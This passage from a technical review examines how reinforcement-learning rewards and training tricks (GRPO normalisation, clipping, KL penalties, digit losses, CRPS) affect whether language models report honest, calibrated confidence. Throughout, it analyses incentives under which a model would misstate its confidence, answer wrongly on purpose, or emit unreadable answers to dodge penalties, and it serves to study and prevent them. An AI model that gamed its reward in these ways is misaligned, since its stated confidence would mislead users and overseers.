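All safe rewards make the honest report best, but they can penalise reports that are too high and too low differently. Suppose a model's chance of being right is 0.7. Under the Brier-based reward, reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under the hybrid, reporting 0.9 lowers it by 0.130 and reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. A model that is unsure of its own accuracy would then do better to err on the low side.

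Tan and colleagues ordered a family of such rewards from most lenient towards overconfidence to most lenient towards underconfidence. The reward for correctness alone is at one end, since it doesn't penalise any misreport. The Brier-based reward is in the middle and the hybrid is at the other end. Overconfidence-4, one of the rewards on the overconfident side, penalises the report of 0.9 by 0.018 and the report of 0.5 by 0.024.

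They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B) Instruct on rewards from this family and measured average accuracy minus average confidence. The models generally became less overconfident as the reward moved towards the underconfident end, except for Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. On BigMath, both the Brier-based reward and the hybrid left Qwen 2.5 well calibrated, so leniency towards underconfidence did not make it markedly underconfident.

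### What a safe reward can cost

A safe reward never gives a worse answer a higher expected reward, but it can weaken the incentive to improve. If a model raises its chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.2, a reward for correctness alone increases by 0.10, the Brier-based reward by 0.03 (from 0.01 to 0.04), and the hybrid by less than 0.02. An improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the three rewards by 0.10, 0.17 and 0.19, respectively. Adding a calibration score therefore shifts the incentive to improve from hard questions to easy ones.

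The hybrid's weak incentive at low probabilities could explain one result that the theory of deliberate errors can't. On easy DeepMath problems, Qwen 2.5's accuracy was 0.531 after training on correctness and 0.331 after training on the hybrid, although the hybrid is safe. Accuracy also fell from 0.394 to 0.226 on medium problems and from 0.419 to 0.292 on hard ones. The relative loss was smallest on the hard problems, where a model that was giving up selectively would have lost most. The model was right on only about half of even the easy problems, so the weak incentive may have slowed its learning. Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation. A larger bonus would restore part of the incentive, but would also make calibration a smaller part of the reward.

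*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found that the Brier-based reward can lower accuracy too. Lee and Lee trained three models on BigMath and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Compared with training on correctness alone, the combined reward lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 66.6% to 66.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Damani and colleagues had reported a loss of only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, but their three benchmarks did not include the competition problems that Lee and Lee added. If the combined reward weakens the incentive on hard questions, the loss should be larger on harder tests.

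Lee and Lee's remedy is to have the model report a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. Their reward penalises the squared difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Qwen2.5-7B recovered most of its lost accuracy, reaching 56.5%, and its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.18. The Llama model reached 56.7%, and its ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

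However, the extra terms make the reward improper. The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a low confidence in its reasoning, in case the answer is wrong, and then reporting a confidence in the answer closer to that number, in case the answer is right. If both extra terms have a weight of 1, a model with a credence of 0.8 in its answer does best to report 0.69. Models trained on the Brier-based reward were still overconfident on average in these tests, so part of the improvement in ECE could come from rewarding understated confidence. A proper reward that is lenient towards underconfidence, such as the hybrid, might achieve something similar without giving any other report a higher expected reward than the honest one.

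### Several answers at once

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier losses. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. Each right answer earns a bonus of 1, but each Brier loss is divided by three, so the bonus is three times the size needed to keep deliberate errors from raising the expected reward.

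On a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can be right, the method's first diagnosis had an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. The method's list contained 0.77 right diagnoses on average, while three separate samples from the single-answer model contained 0.65. But the single-answer model's diagnosis was right 55% of the time, while the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time.

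On a version of HotpotQA in which every question lacked at least one relevant paragraph, training on several answers made calibration worse, with an ECE of 0.31 for the first answer, against 0.13 for the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of its answers had to be right, but the right answer was on the list only 27% of the time. A lower total would have earned a higher expected reward, but the model did not learn this during training. Training with single confidences presents a similar difficulty, because a model that almost never writes the honest number has little chance to learn it.

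A developer could instead treat the whole list as one forecast, with "None of the above" as an additional outcome, and apply a score for several outcomes. This brings back the original problem. Suppose the model's credences in three possible answers are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the reward is a bonus of 1 if the top answer is right, minus the Brier loss summed over all outcomes. If the model lists all three answers with its true credences, its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.66 = −0.26. If it lists only the first answer and puts the remaining 0.6 on "None of the above", its expected reward rises to −0.08. If it lists only absurd answers and puts everything on "None of the above", its reward is 0.

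The log score gives the same order, with expected rewards of −0.69, −0.27 and 0. Both scores are strictly proper for any fixed list of outcomes, but here the model writes the list, and a shorter list leaves less to be uncertain about. One way to counter this is to reward every right answer on the list, as Puri and colleagues do.

In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) also ask for a full distribution with "None of the above", but they adapt the reward that Damani and colleagues used for single answers. Their version appears to apply the Brier loss only to the answer with the highest confidence, and the model receives −1 if its probabilities don't add up to 1. In the example above, a model that lists all three answers and one that lists only the first would both have an expected reward of 0.16, so the model gains nothing by shortening the list. But it also gets no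 direct reward for dividing the remaining 0.6 correctly, since giving the second answer 0.35 and the third 0.25 earns the same as the reverse.

Stating a distribution instead of a single confidence still improved calibration a good deal. After training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had an average ECE on open-ended questions of 0.093 with a distribution and 0.254 with a single confidence. On multiple-choice questions the figures were 0.180 and 0.318. Accuracy was almost the same with both formats. Much of the calibration advantage existed before training, when ECE on the open-ended questions was 0.331 with a distribution and 0.630 with a single confidence. Since both formats used nearly the same Brier reward, the difference comes mainly from making the model consider alternatives before giving a number.

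## How the training algorithm changes which report scores best

Training algorithms seldom use a score exactly as the developer wrote it. They rescale rewards, cut off extreme values and add penalties, and some of these changes make a dishonest report score best. A developer can therefore choose a strictly proper score and still train a model to misreport its probabilities.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

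GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each reward in the group and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 and the model samples two forecasts of it, 0.8 and 0.9. With the negative Brier score as the reward, 0.9 scores 0.03 higher than 0.8 if the event happens and 0.17 lower if it doesn't. On average, the correct forecast, 0.8, scores 0.01 higher.

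With two responses, however, GRPO always turns the better reward into +1 and the worse one into −1. The forecast of 0.9 gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest, which averages +0.6, so the model learns to report 0.9. The Brier score deters exaggeration by making the occasional loss much larger than the usual gain. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss and the gain the same size, as they are under absolute error, which rewards reports of 0 or 1.

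In larger groups the effect is less crude but has the same cause. All the forecasts in a group face the same outcome, so their standard deviation depends on which outcome occurs. Let q(k) be the probability of outcome k, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the rewards if k occurs. Dividing by σ(k) makes the average update count outcome k with a weight of q(k)/σ(k) instead of q(k). The model is then learning to report

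q̃(k) = (q(k)/σ(k)) / Σⱼ (q(j)/σ(j)).

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for large groups and any number of outcomes, ignoring a small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation. If an event has a probability of 0.8 and the standard deviations are 0.1 when it happens and 0.3 when it doesn't, the weights are 0.8/0.1 = 8 and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67, so the target is 8/8.67, or 0.92.

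Subtracting the group average does no such harm, because for a given outcome it shifts every reward in the group by the same amount and so preserves the differences between responses. The average includes each response's own reward, which multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G for a group of G responses. With eight responses, the expected update is seven eighths as large but points in the same direction.

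The distortion is also self-reinforcing. Suppose a model's forecasts of a yes-or-no event cluster closely around r. Under any smooth proper score with threshold weight ω, a small increase in the forecast raises the reward in proportion to (1 − r)ω(r) if the event happens and lowers it in proportion to rω(r) if it doesn't. The weight cancels, so the reward's standard deviations in the two cases are in the ratio (1 − r) to r. The target odds are then the true odds multiplied by the odds of r. If the true probability is 0.8 and the forecasts start around 0.5, the target is 0.8. Once the forecasts reach 0.8, the target is 0.94, and once they reach 0.94, it is 0.98. Switching from the Brier score to the log or spherical score doesn't help, because the ratio is the same for all of them.

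Ye and colleagues show that, with three or more outcomes, the target is overconfident (sharper than the true probabilities) if likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations. Otherwise, it can be flatter or favour a different outcome. For example, true probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with standard deviations of (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) give a target of (0.29, 0.53, 0.18), which favours the second outcome instead of the first.

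### Experiments with and without the division

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compared GRPO with three methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. The first was GRPO without that step. The second, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each reward with the average of the other responses' rewards. The third, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a separate model to predict the average reward. All four used the log score as the reward.

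The first task was a simulation with 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of yes answers. The model was a table that listed, for each category, the probability of reporting each number from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second task, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing one gene in laboratory cells would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Bereket and Leskovec took the answers from a real experiment and chose equal numbers of yes and no cases.

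| Training method | Simulation ECE | Simulation accuracy | Gene ECE | Gene AUROC | Gene accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

In the simulation, GRPO ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every other category. This accounts for its ECE, since the rates above one half averaged roughly 0.75, which is 0.24 below the reported 0.99. Accuracy didn't drop, because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below one half.

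The gene experiment shows GRPO near its worst. Its reward on validation questions began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the forecasts would settle. A developer who watched that reward would have stopped sooner and had a less overconfident model.

Bereket and Leskovec also tested whether calibration is affected by the limit that GRPO and PPO place on how much one update can change the model. In the simulation, even a very tight limit made almost no difference.

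They did not train a model on the Brier score, though they calculated that it should have the same problem. Turtel and colleagues had seen signs of this problem when they used a Brier reward on Polymarket questions. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts can be right, but this model sometimes gave a probability of 0 to events described in its reasoning as merely very unlikely. However, removing the division also led the model to mix Chinese with English and write broken sentences.

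Ye and colleagues tested both scores on questions with several possible outcomes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search an archive of news articles and then forecast events from Polymarket. They did four training runs, using the Brier and log rewards each with and without the division. The table gives results for 3,188 test forecasts after 39 training steps. The losses include unreadable forecasts, which received the worst possible score.

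| Reward | Divided by standard deviation | Brier loss | Log loss | Unreadable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |

The division made both losses worse under both rewards. On the same test events, GLM-4.5-Air had a Brier loss of 0.731 before training, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Giving every outcome the same probability would have given a loss of 0.771.

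Unreadable forecasts explain part of the gap under the Brier reward. Each one adds a loss of 2, and leaving them out reduces the gap from 0.090 to about 0.04. Under the log reward, the gap stays at about 0.09 even without them.

Among readable forecasts, the division had no significant effect on how often the outcome rated most likely was correct. Ye and colleagues split the Brier loss into parts and found that most of the damage was to calibration, with little to the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The forecasts had become too sharp. There was only one run of each kind, but the results agree with the theory and the earlier experiments.

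In all these experiments, the responses in a group share an outcome that the model can't affect. When a model reports its confidence in its own answers, one group can contain both correct and incorrect answers, and GRPO divides all their rewards by the same standard deviation. If the group is large and the answers vary independently, the standard deviation is nearly the same each time, so dividing by it should cause little distortion. But if the model gives the same answer in every response, the answers are all correct or all incorrect, so the standard deviation again depends on the outcome and the distortion returns.

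### Flooring the score and clipping the report

Developers usually cap the log loss, which could otherwise be infinite. Ye and colleagues capped the loss by treating any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001. This limits the loss to 6.91, but the score is no longer proper.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.0005. If it happens, the floored loss is 6.91 whether the forecast was 0.0005 or 0. If it doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.0005 has a loss of about 0.0005 and a forecast of 0 has none. Reporting 0 is therefore better. In general, for an event with a probability δ below the floor, Ye and colleagues calculate that reporting 0 lowers the expected loss by

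−(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ),

which is roughly δ.

Reporting 0 can also score better than reporting honestly when the probability is above the floor. At a probability of 0.0015, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.0113, while a report of 0 has an expected loss of 0.0104. The honest report has the lower expected loss only when the probability is above about 0.0027, nearly three times the floor.

The gain is tiny for one rare event, but it adds up across many unlikely outcomes. If a hundred outcomes have probabilities of 0.0005 each and one has the remaining 0.95, reporting a probability of 1 for the likely outcome lowers the expected floored loss by 0.049. The floor therefore matters most for forecasts over long lists, such as a vocabulary of tokens.

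For a yes-or-no event, a developer can avoid this by clipping the report instead of flooring the score. The developer changes any report below 0.001 to 0.001 and any report above 0.999 to 0.999, then applies the log score. Reports of 0 and 0.0005 now have the same loss whether or not the event happens, so reporting 0 has no advantage over an honest 0.0005. The score is still proper, although all reports below 0.001 get the same loss. With more than two outcomes, raising small probabilities to a minimum makes the total exceed 1, and scoring the raised numbers without rescaling them is the same as flooring the score.

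Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a clipped log reward to train models to state their confidence. The model answered a question, then wrote a whole number from 0 to 10, which they divided by ten, clipped slightly away from 0 and 1, and scored. They rescaled the reward to run from −1 to 1, which doesn't change the best number to report. Training treated the answer as fixed and changed only how the model wrote its confidence, so the model had no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

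On a coarse scale like this one, the clipping value determines when the model should report 0. If 0 is scored as 0.001, reporting 0 scores better on average than reporting 1 only when the chance of being right is below about 2.2%. If 0 is scored as 0.01, the threshold is about 4.0%. Under the Brier score, it would be 5%, halfway between 0% and 10%.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Damani and colleagues had also kept the calibration reward from affecting the answer, but their model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The TriviaQA result shows that confidence can separate them well under this restriction, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to identify why their results differed.

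The improvement carried over unevenly to other questions. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions, ECE was 0.293, no better than the untrained model's 0.282, though AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

### Scoring the number or the probabilities of writing it

Reinforcement learning scores only the number that the model happens to write, out of all those it might have written. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, score all the numbers at once. If qᵢ is the model's probability of writing the whole number i as a percentage, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their loss is

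Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)².

This is the average Brier loss of a number sampled from the model. A developer can compute it without sampling, and so can reduce it by gradient descent. The developer also has no group of rewards to standardise.

Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Let η be that chance. The expected loss is then

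Σᵢ qᵢ (i/100 − η)² + η(1 − η).

As with the ordinary Brier score, only the first term depends on the report. That term is a weighted average of squared distances from η, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the number nearest η. If η is 0.667, the model scores best by always writing 67.

The formula has the same form as the average squared distance from the correct answer, which is improper for a forecast over disease grades because it rewards certainty in one grade. Certainty in one number is harmless here because each number stands for a probability, so a model that is certain to write 67 still reports doubt about its answer. But reading the probabilities qᵢ as the model's confidence in its estimate is misleading, because the loss drives them towards 0 and 1 whatever the evidence.

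Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 responses to HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE, before and after | Average ECE on all five, before and after | Average AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480, 0.041 | 0.277, 0.108 | 0.59, 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631, 0.421 | 0.378, 0.287 | 0.62, 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677, 0.103 | 0.439, 0.188 | 0.52, 0.68 |

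Qwen2.5-7B remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it was trained on. The theorem identifies the best report but doesn't guarantee that a short training run will reach it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that practical results also depend on the data, the model and the optimisation.

The method can also help with models that outsiders can't train. Li and colleagues used the Llama model to rate answers by GPT-4o, and Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

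### Rewarding a sampled answer

A developer may see only whether the option a model chose was right. A reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one leads to overconfidence, but a small change to it leads to honest probabilities. If the model chooses option a with probability pₐ, and cₐ is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

cₐ − pₐ.

*Narrow Decision Models* credits this observation to Anthony Maio, who used the reward to train a small open model. The simplest form of reinforcement learning multiplies the reward by the gradient of ln pₐ. Since pₐ∇ln pₐ = ∇pₐ, the average update over all the options the model might choose is

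Σₐ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)².

*Narrow Decision Models* points out that this update is exactly half the one that would reduce the Brier loss directly. The model learns from the Brier score over all the options even though the developer sees the result of only one choice at a time. If an option is right 80% of the time and the model chooses it with probability 0.9, its average reward is −0.1, which pushes the probability down. At 0.8 the average reward is zero, so it no longer pushes the probability down.

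The identity depends on treating the reward as a fixed number in each update, even though it contains pₐ. Suppose one of two options is right 80% of the time and the other is right the remaining 20%. Choosing the first with probability 0.8 gives an average reward of 0, but choosing it with probability 0.65 gives 0.045. The ordinary update leads the model to report 0.8, whereas differentiating the whole average reward, including the pₐ inside it, would train it to report 0.65.

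### Penalties for unreadable answers

Models sometimes write no probability, or one that the scoring program can't read, and the developer has to choose a reward for these cases. A reward of zero would be a mistake if the reward for other answers is the negative of their Brier loss, because zero is then the best possible reward and the model could earn it by never making a forecast.

An honest forecast of a yes-or-no event has an expected Brier loss of at most 0.25, so a loss of 0.25 for unreadable answers is just enough to keep an honest forecaster from preferring them. But a model isn't honest at the start of training. If it reports 0.9 for events that happen half the time, its expected loss is 0.41, and it can improve its reward by giving unreadable answers instead. Turtel and colleagues used a loss of 0.25 for evaluation but the maximum of 1 in training, which makes an unreadable answer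 no better than the worst forecast. Bereket and Leskovec similarly gave unreadable answers a reward of ln 0.01, the lowest possible for a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99.

Ye and colleagues prove that penalties for bad formatting don't change the best forecast if valid answers carry no penalty and the model can make its best forecasts in a valid format. The same reasoning applies to Turtel and colleagues' penalties for gibberish, which don't depend on the number the model reports.

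These penalties can still affect learning, especially when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose three readable forecasts receive rewards of −0.01, −0.04 and −0.09. After standardisation, the best and worst are 2.42 apart. If the group also contains an unreadable answer with a reward of −1, that gap falls to 0.19, and all three readable forecasts have positive standardised rewards. The update then trains the model to write readable answers but provides little signal about which number to report.

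### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and multiplied by a coefficient β. It helps to keep the text coherent, but it moves the optimum. If π₀(r) is the starting model's probability of writing the number r, and R(r) is that number's average reward, the best probability of writing r is proportional to

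π₀(r) e^(R(r)/β).

The result is a compromise between the honest number and the numbers the starting model tends to report. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, but its stated confidences start out normally distributed around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a Brier reward, the best distribution is centred on 0.66 when β = 0.005 and on 0.61 when β = 0.001. An overconfident model therefore remains slightly overconfident, even with unlimited training. This calculation treats the number as the whole response, but in practice the penalty also covers the model's reasoning.

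The choice of score affects how strong this pull is, because a small misreport lowers the expected score more where the score's threshold weight is higher. At a probability of 0.6, the log score counteracts the pull about twice as strongly as the Brier score, and at 0.05 about ten times as strongly. Multiplying either reward by ten would weaken the pull as much as dividing β by ten.

Bereket and Leskovec used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 in the gene experiment, and the three methods that didn't divide by the standard deviation still reached an ECE of 0.04 or less. Turtel and colleagues started with 0.005 but regularly replaced the reference model with the current one, so the penalty slowed changes without keeping the model close to its original behavior. Ye and colleagues used no penalty.

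## Training language models on scores that credit near misses

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't distinguish between numerical answers that are nearly right and ones that are far off, such as 199 and 900 when the right answer is 200. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, its cross-entropy losses on the digits 2, 0 and 0 add up to minus the logarithm of the probability it gives 200. If that probability is 0.6, the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 is on 199 or on 900.

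This is the log score over all the numbers the model could write, so it is strictly proper. With enough data, a model trained on it would still learn to put probability near the truth, because some similar questions would have 199 as their answer and hardly any would have 900. A model trained on a score that credits near misses might learn this from fewer examples.

### Distances between digits

The simplest way to make a loss depend on distance is to measure the distance for each digit. *Regress, Don't Guess* (Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues, 2025) introduced Number Token Loss, which developers add to cross-entropy. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) gives formulas for the two versions of this loss. One squares the difference between the correct digit and the average digit under the model's probabilities. The other is the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average distance from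 the correct digit under the same probabilities.

The squared version, used alone, is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the average of the model's predicted distribution. If the correct digit is always 5, a model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 9 gets a perfect score. The Wasserstein version removes such ties but is improper, because average distance alone is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the median.

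Adding cross-entropy reduces this distortion without removing it. Suppose the answer is 20 with probability 0.8 and 29 with probability 0.2. If cross-entropy and the Wasserstein version have equal weight, the best report for a final digit of 0 is 0.97. If the Wasserstein version has a weight of 0.3, the best report is 0.92, which is still above the true probability of 0.8.

Another approach is to change the target. Gaussian cross-entropy replaces the single correct digit with a bell curve centred on it, so that neighbouring digits get some credit. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) similarly trains towards a target that favours nearby tokens, alongside ordinary cross-entropy. These soft targets do reward hedging. With a bell curve of standard deviation 0.5, if the digit is certain to be 5, a model scores best by reporting 0.79 for 5 and 0.11 each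 for 4 and 6.

Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, use a loss that avoids both problems. Let r be the list of differences between the model's digit probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the rest. The main part of the loss is

Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ rᵢ rⱼ,

where Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of digits i and j, which is 1 for identical digits and falls as they move apart. With the similarities that Zuo and colleagues use, certainty in 4 when the answer is 3 costs 0.24, and certainty in 7 costs 1.73. A second part of the loss penalises differences that change abruptly from one digit to the next.

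Zuo and colleagues point out that the main part of the loss is zero only when the model is certain of the correct digit. This part is also strictly proper. If the digits have true probabilities q, the expected loss is the same formula applied to the gap between the report and q, plus a constant, so only reporting q minimizes it. The second part has the same form and keeps the whole loss strictly proper. If different digits had no similarity, the main part would be the Brier score.

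The table shows how each loss would treat the final digit in the example of 20 and 29 if it were used alone.

| Loss on one digit | Proper? | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Strictly | 0.8 on 0, 0.2 on 9 |
| Number Token Loss, squared | Not strictly | Anything with an average of 1.8 |
| Number Token Loss, Wasserstein | No | Certainty in 0 |
| Gaussian cross-entropy | No | 0.70 on 0, 0.10 on 1, 0.02 on 8, 0.18 on 9 |
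| Similarity loss of Zuo and colleagues | Strictly | 0.8 on 0, 0.2 on 9 |

Zuo and colleagues added their loss to cross-entropy and tested models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters on mathematics problems, arithmetic, clock reading and questions about charts. Models trained with the added loss were more accurate than those trained with cross-entropy alone, and often more accurate than those trained with the other digit losses. But the tests mainly counted exactly correct answers, which doesn't show whether the models' probabilities improved.

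Digit losses also measure the wrong distance, because they ignore place value. When the answer is 200, the Wasserstein version gives a penalty of 1 if the model puts all its probability on a first digit of 3, which leads to an answer of at least 300. It gives a penalty of 9 if the model puts all its probability on a final digit of 9 after 20, which leads to 209. One later method, Numerical Token Integrity Loss, weights digits by their place and also scores the reconstructed number, but Zuo and colleagues note that this takes several times as long to compute.

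Time-series models often avoid the problem by giving each small range of values its own token. *Fine-Tuning a Time Series Foundation Model with Wasserstein Loss* (2024) does this with 4,094 ranges and uses the distance between their centres in its loss. When the target is a single correct value, the loss is still the average distance to that value under the model's probabilities, so the basic form of the loss is improper.

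### Scoring a group of sampled numbers

Reinforcement learning can score the complete number the model writes. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* and other papers reward each sampled answer with its negative squared error. This reward is highest when every sample equals the model's expected value for the quantity, so it trains the model to stop varying its answers even when it is uncertain.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead treat the samples as one forecast. The model answers each question 12 times, and the reward for the group is its negative CRPS:

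R = −(1/K) Σₖ |xₖ − y| + (1/2K²) Σₖ Σₗ |xₖ − xₗ|,

where x₁ to x_K are the sampled numbers and y is the correct one. The second term is the reward for spread. Each sample's own reward is its leave-one-out contribution, the group's reward minus what the reward would have been without that sample.

In their example, the target is 5 and the samples are 3, 4 and 8. The average distance from the target is 2, and the spread term is 1.11, so R is −0.89. Removing each sample in turn gives these credits:

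| Sample | Squared-error reward | R without it | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | −1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.25 | 0.36 |

The squared-error reward ranks 8 last. The CRPS reward ranks it level with 4, because without 8 both remaining samples would be too low. The CRPS reward makes the group of samples match where the answer might be, without requiring any single sample to hedge towards the middle.

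Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on five tasks. In two, taken from *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025), the model reads a program and predicts either the running time of a kernel (a small graphics-processor program) or the memory use of a Python program. In the other three, it reads a molecule's text formula and predicts a chemical property. For the first three columns of results below, they averaged 32 samples per question and measured rank correlation for the code tasks (higher is better) and root-mean-square error for the molecules (lower is better). The last three columns give the CRPS of the samples, normalised within each task.

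| Task | Cross-entropy | Squared-error reward | CRPS reward | CRPS: cross-entropy | CRPS: squared error | CRPS: CRPS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel latency | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.307 | 0.411 | 0.339 |
| Program memory | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Solubility | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.279 |
| Hydration energy | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.420 |
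| Lipophilicity | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 | 0.505 | 0.561 | 0.498 |

The CRPS reward gave the best average prediction on every task. Part of the reason may be that errors on opposite sides of the correct value cancel when averaged. On kernel latency, the samples fell on both sides of the correct value for 53.6% of questions with the CRPS reward and 37.7% with the squared-error reward.

The squared-error reward suppressed variation, as the theory predicts. On the memory task, the standard deviation of the model's samples was 2,070 bytes after training with cross-entropy, 303 with the CRPS reward and 0.002 with the squared-error reward.

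Park and colleagues also measured how often 90% prediction intervals contained the correct value. Across the five tasks, the average gap from 90% was 0.03 for the CRPS reward, 0.15 for cross-entropy and 0.42 for squared error. They first rescaled each model's spread to fit the data, so the result shows that the CRPS-trained model varied its answers more where its errors were larger, but not that its original intervals had the right width.

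Sensitivity to distance explains only some of the improvement. In one variant, Park and colleagues kept the leave-one-out credit but replaced CRPS with a log score. This variant achieved half of the CRPS reward's improvement over the squared-error reward on kernel latency (0.63), nearly all of it on hydration energy (2.368), and none on solubility (0.880). Keeping CRPS but dropping leave-one-out credit gave 0.62 on kernel latency. The repeated evaluations drew new samples from the trained models, so small differences between variants could reflect chance in training.

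### The bias of a small group

The formula for R pairs each sample with every sample, including itself. A sample's distance from itself is zero, so the spread term is on average only (K − 1)/K of its correct value. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the reward as slightly conservative about spread. Leave-one-out credit doesn't change the average update, because the reward of the other samples doesn't depend on the one being credited. The model therefore learns to maximise R itself, with its reduced reward for spread.

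The effect is easiest to see for a quantity that is either 0 or 1. Let q be the true probability of 1 and s the model's probability of sampling 1. The expected loss is

s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q − ((K − 1)/K) s(1 − s).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best sampling probability:

s = ½ + (q − ½) K/(K − 1),

capped at 0 and 1. If q is 0.8, the best s is 0.83 with 12 samples and 0.9 with 4. With 12 samples, any true probability above about 0.958 becomes 1.

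The same formula applies at every threshold of a numerical forecast, with cumulative probabilities in place of q and s. The best forecast therefore cuts a fraction 1/(2K) of the probability from each end of the true distribution and rescales the rest. With K = 12 samples, the model scores best if it never answers below the 4.2nd percentile or above the 95.8th. Its 90% intervals would then contain 82.5% of outcomes, or 67.5% with 4 samples. Rescaling the spread afterwards, as Park and colleagues did before measuring coverage, would hide much of this shortfall.

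The correction is to average over pairs of different samples only, which means dividing by 2K(K − 1) instead of 2K²:

R = −(1/K) Σₖ |xₖ − y| + (1/(2K(K − 1))) Σₖ Σₗ |xₖ − xₗ|.

This version equals the true negative CRPS on average for any K of at least 2. Park and colleagues use the uncorrected version. In their example, the correction would change the credits for 3, 4 and 8 to −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67, so only 8, which is on the opposite side of the target from the other two samples, would receive a positive credit.

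A larger distortion may come from GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation. Park and colleagues regard the division as useful because it lets them keep the same settings for targets of very different sizes. But when the target is either 0 or 1, a group contains at most two different CRPS rewards, and the higher one always goes to the samples that match the outcome. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes the update the same as under a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which trains the model to give its more likely answer every time.

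The effect is less extreme with many possible values, but it could help explain why the CRPS-trained model's samples for kernel latency had a standard deviation of only 0.005 milliseconds, compared with 0.014 after cross-entropy training. The small-sample bias alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference. Training without the division would test this explanation directly.

### Weather models trained on CRPS

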